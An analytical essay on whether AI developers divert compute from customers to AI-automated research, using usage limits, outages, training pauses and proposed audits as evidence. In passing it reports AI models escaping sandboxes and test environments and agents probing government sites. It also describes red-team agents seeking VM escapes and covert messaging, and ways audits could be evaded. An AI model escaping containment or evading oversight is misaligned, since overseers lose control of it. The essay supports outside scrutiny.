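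Changes in customer limits after a developer gets new chips help show where the added compute is going. Anthropic raised its limits in May 2026 on the day it announced the SpaceX deal, as one would expect in an ordinary shortage. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026, about three times as much as the SpaceX site provided, and more from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. An observer could use these dates for later tests by writing down in advance how much limits should rise when the capacity arrives, allowing for growth in the number of customers.

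Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics for research automation in combination, so that some can make up for others' weaknesses. The gain can be large. If each of the five parts of the pattern were twice as likely under diversion as without it, and the parts were independent, seeing all five would give a likelihood ratio of 2⁵, or 32.

But the parts aren't independent. A developer that loses money on flat-rate subscribers might lower their weekly limits. The lower limits would apply at all hours, and rivals' customers would notice nothing. Cloud-hosted copies would work normally, because their users pay by the token. New chips wouldn't lead the developer to raise the limits, because it already had enough chips and lowered the limits to stop losing money. This one pricing decision would produce four of the five parts. Only the fifth, a stall in tokens or revenue while compute grows,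 could still distinguish it from diversion, and lower limits might cause that too. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would therefore greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

### Better models also attract customers

Research automation and shortages can increase together without any diversion, because better models cause both. An agent that can run a developer's experiments can also do much of a customer's work, so customers will want to use it more.

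This may be what happened in 2026. One explanation Epoch AI considers for that year's faster revenue growth is that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Willison cites figures showing that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Over the same months, agents were taking over more of Anthropic's research. Someone who plotted AI-led research against customers' complaints about limits could easily assume that the research caused the complaints.

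Greater efficiency can also add to demand. Axios describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises demand so much that total consumption increases. The compute needed for each answer has been falling, but usage has grown faster. If AI researchers reduce the compute per answer further, the shortage may get worse even if the developer moves no chips away from customers.

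In the illustration, ordinary shortages might produce symptoms in 80 percent of quarters instead of 60 after the launch of a much better model. The likelihood ratio of a symptom would then fall to 1.125, so a symptom would raise the probability of diversion only from 2 percent to 2.2 percent. Evidence that AI is doing more of the research could still justify a higher starting probability, because the developer would then have more reason to divert compute. Doubling the starting probability to 4 percent would bring the result to 4.5 percent, but nearly all of that increase would come from the evidence about research rather than the symptom.

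Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a way to measure that motive. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, Tadepalli assumes that

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, one more chip in research adds about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as much progress as it did before. An extra chip's contribution returns to its old level only once research compute has also doubled. Tadepalli therefore argues that AI gives Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to the help its researchers get from AI.

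But the incentive needn't harm customers if the same improvement lets the developer earn 46 percent more from them per hour of chip time. The developer can also expand research without giving it a larger share of compute. At Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in compute spending, research compute would double every six months with a constant share.

The period before a model's release can help distinguish diversion from a shortage caused by the model's popularity. A developer's staff can use a new model for research before anyone outside can buy it, so during those weeks the model can make research compute more valuable without bringing in any customers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI) notes that including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up of Anthropic's progress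 from about 1.7 times to 1.9. A cut in service that began when staff got a model and ended when customers got it would be harder to blame on the model's popularity. But outsiders would need to know when internal use began, which developers often disclose late or never.

### Anthropic from February to September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of the company's research and development led by AI rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If research automation usually led to reduced service, Anthropic's customers should have noticed the change during those months.

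*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no people involved). None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90 percent was at least a collaboration between people and AI. A Claude model may score Claude's work too highly, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

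An outside assessment suggests that research was also getting faster. The testing group METR spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Tadepalli thinks that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for the growth in research compute.

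During the same six months, Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in March, then reversed the cut in Claude Code and raised several other limits in May. A Claude Code subscriber could use more in August than in February. Service for these customers therefore improved during the sharpest rise in research automation that any developer has reported. Anthropic may not have moved any chips away from them, or its total supply of chips may have grown fast enough to hide a rising share for research, which would be consistent with the company's accounts.

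The weekly limits fell in September, after automation rose. The table compares the September and March cuts with the joint pattern.

| Part of the pattern | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises while tokens or revenue stall | No, revenue was soaring | No, compute spending grew faster, but revenue rose by nearly half |
| Cuts hold at all hours | No, only at weekday peaks | Yes |
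| Rivals are unaffected | No, OpenAI, Google and GitHub were also short that spring | Largely, since OpenAI was generous with Codex in October |
| Cloud-hosted copies stay normal | Unclear | Unclear |
| New chips bring no relief | No, limits rose in May | Partly, since Anthropic removed one limit on its top individual plan in November |

The September cut lacks the most informative part of the pattern, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly and the company was presumably serving many more tokens than in the spring.

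### What happened when research stopped

The test also works in reverse. If research is taking chips that customers could use, service might improve when research stops. A pause that follows a security incident is especially useful for this test because customer demand did not affect its timing. Suppose half of a developer's compute goes to research, and a pause frees a fifth of that half for customers. Serving compute would immediately rise by 20 percent. By comparison, a fleet that triples in a year grows by only about 3 percent in eleven days, so customers ought to notice the difference.

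OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. Service appeared to improve, as the share of hours with an open incident fell from 58 percent in July to 9 percent in August.

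However, the improvement must have begun before OpenAI started restricting work on its Astra model on 7 August, and so before it announced the pause on 18 August. If the first six days of August had been as bad as July, they alone would have brought the month's figure to 11 percent. Customers probably got few of the freed chips anyway, because OpenAI's researchers switched most of that compute to other models.

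The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, should have been a better test, because it included running models with tools, and servers that do this can easily answer customers instead. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. The article adds that the pause applied only to internal research and that ChatGPT and the API were unaffected. That rules out a disruption more clearly than it rules out an improvement, but the article mentions no gain for customers.

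OpenAI had other uses for the chips. It planned a new training run with more safeguards instead of restarting the one in which the incident had occurred, so it had reason to keep a large cluster ready. It also used its strongest models to attack its own defences, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents looking for ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI used a lot of compute for this red-teaming, some of it probably during the pause, and all of it counts as research compute.

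In October, OpenAI repeatedly reset usage allowances in Codex, so customers who had used theirs up could start again early. But training had already resumed by then. If the resets had depended on chips freed by the pause, they should have come in late September and stopped when training restarted.

Competition for users explains the resets better. Anthropic had just lowered the weekly limits in Claude Code, Codex's main rival, and programmers who had run out of Claude mid-project were good prospects for OpenAI. Resets also use less compute than a permanently higher limit, because each one lasts only until the next scheduled reset and doesn't help people who have used little of their allowance. OpenAI may also have had new chips, since its fleet would grow by about 10 percent in a month at its recent rate.

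Anthropic provides a weaker test from the same period. 北京商报 reports that the company paused non-essential training after its models had broken out of test environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. If that training had been using chips that could have served customers, Anthropic could have raised customers' limits in September. It lowered them instead, although the paused training may have used very little compute.

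The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November could be more informative, because it affects pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. If Anthropic uses the pretraining cluster to serve customers during the delay, usage limits should rise or answers should get faster in December, and the gain should disappear when pretraining starts in January. By 5 December it was too early to tell. Demand from offices will fall over Christmas, so better service in the last week of December would be poor evidence that the cluster was serving customers.

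Even a clear improvement in service during a pause wouldn't prove diversion. Customers in an ordinary shortage would also benefit from chips that research had stopped using, even if research's share of compute had been constant for years. An improvement would show only that the developer can move chips between the two uses within weeks and is willing to do so. OpenAI's pauses suggest that, over such short periods, chips tend to stay in research when a project stops. More evidence may come, because OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

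### Diversion that customers don't notice

A developer can also divert a large amount of compute without producing any of these symptoms. Suppose research's share of its compute rises from 50 to 65 percent in six months, while its total compute grows 1.73-fold, a rate that would triple it in a year. The compute left for serving customers still grows by 21 percent. If better software also lets each chip answer 30 percent more requests, the developer can handle 57 percent more requests than before. Customers whose demand grew by half would notice no shortage. Under the old split, however, the developer could have handled 125 percent more requests, so customers have 30 percent less capacity than they would have had. They might have received the difference as lower prices or higher limits.

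A developer could also avoid attention by making the change gradually. Lowering an allowance by 2 percent a week for 15 weeks reduces it by 26 percent, in steps too small for most people to notice. The developer could time bigger steps to follow a new model's launch, when everyone expects a shortage, or rent extra chips for the worst weeks, at a high short-term price. If governments or investors began to treat tighter limits as a warning, developers would have more reason to use these tactics, and the sign would become less reliable.

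When some diversions are hidden, an observer learns less from both good and bad service. In the illustration, customers noticed 90 percent of large diversions, so a quarter without symptoms lowered the probability of diversion from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If growth and careful timing hid enough diversions that customers noticed only 65 percent, a quarter without symptoms would lower the probability only to about 1.8 percent, and a quarter with symptoms would raise it only to about 2.2 percent.

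Estimates of total compute are often too rough to show whether a developer has diverted compute from customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud business and its other products. DeepMind could have gained several hundred thousand H100-equivalents from Google's cloud customers and still been well within that range.

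### Audited figures from inside

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more direct way to find out. Each developer would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In an invented example, 19 percent of compute goes to serving customers, 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable and 7 percent is idle. The idle figure would help outsiders tell diversion from a slow start at a new data centre.

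Dean and Larsen want these disclosures mainly so that developers can slow AI progress in a way that others can verify. In a second example, the developer caps research on more capable models at 20 percent of its compute, and customers get 51 percent. Such a slowdown would move compute from research to customers, who should then see higher usage limits.

An audit could still be inaccurate or evaded. A developer could run research on chips outside the audited fleet or label research on more capable models as something else. Some work for customers also contributes to research, because developers train new models on part of it. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all compute, an audit would detect a rise of 15 percentage points in the research share but could miss a rise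 of 3.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can let outsiders see data of this kind. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw figures on the compute used for training in each domain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still publish its broadest conclusions. An evaluator with similar access to the full division of compute could limit its public statement to whether research's share had risen by more than ten percentage points since the last visit, which would tell competitors very little.
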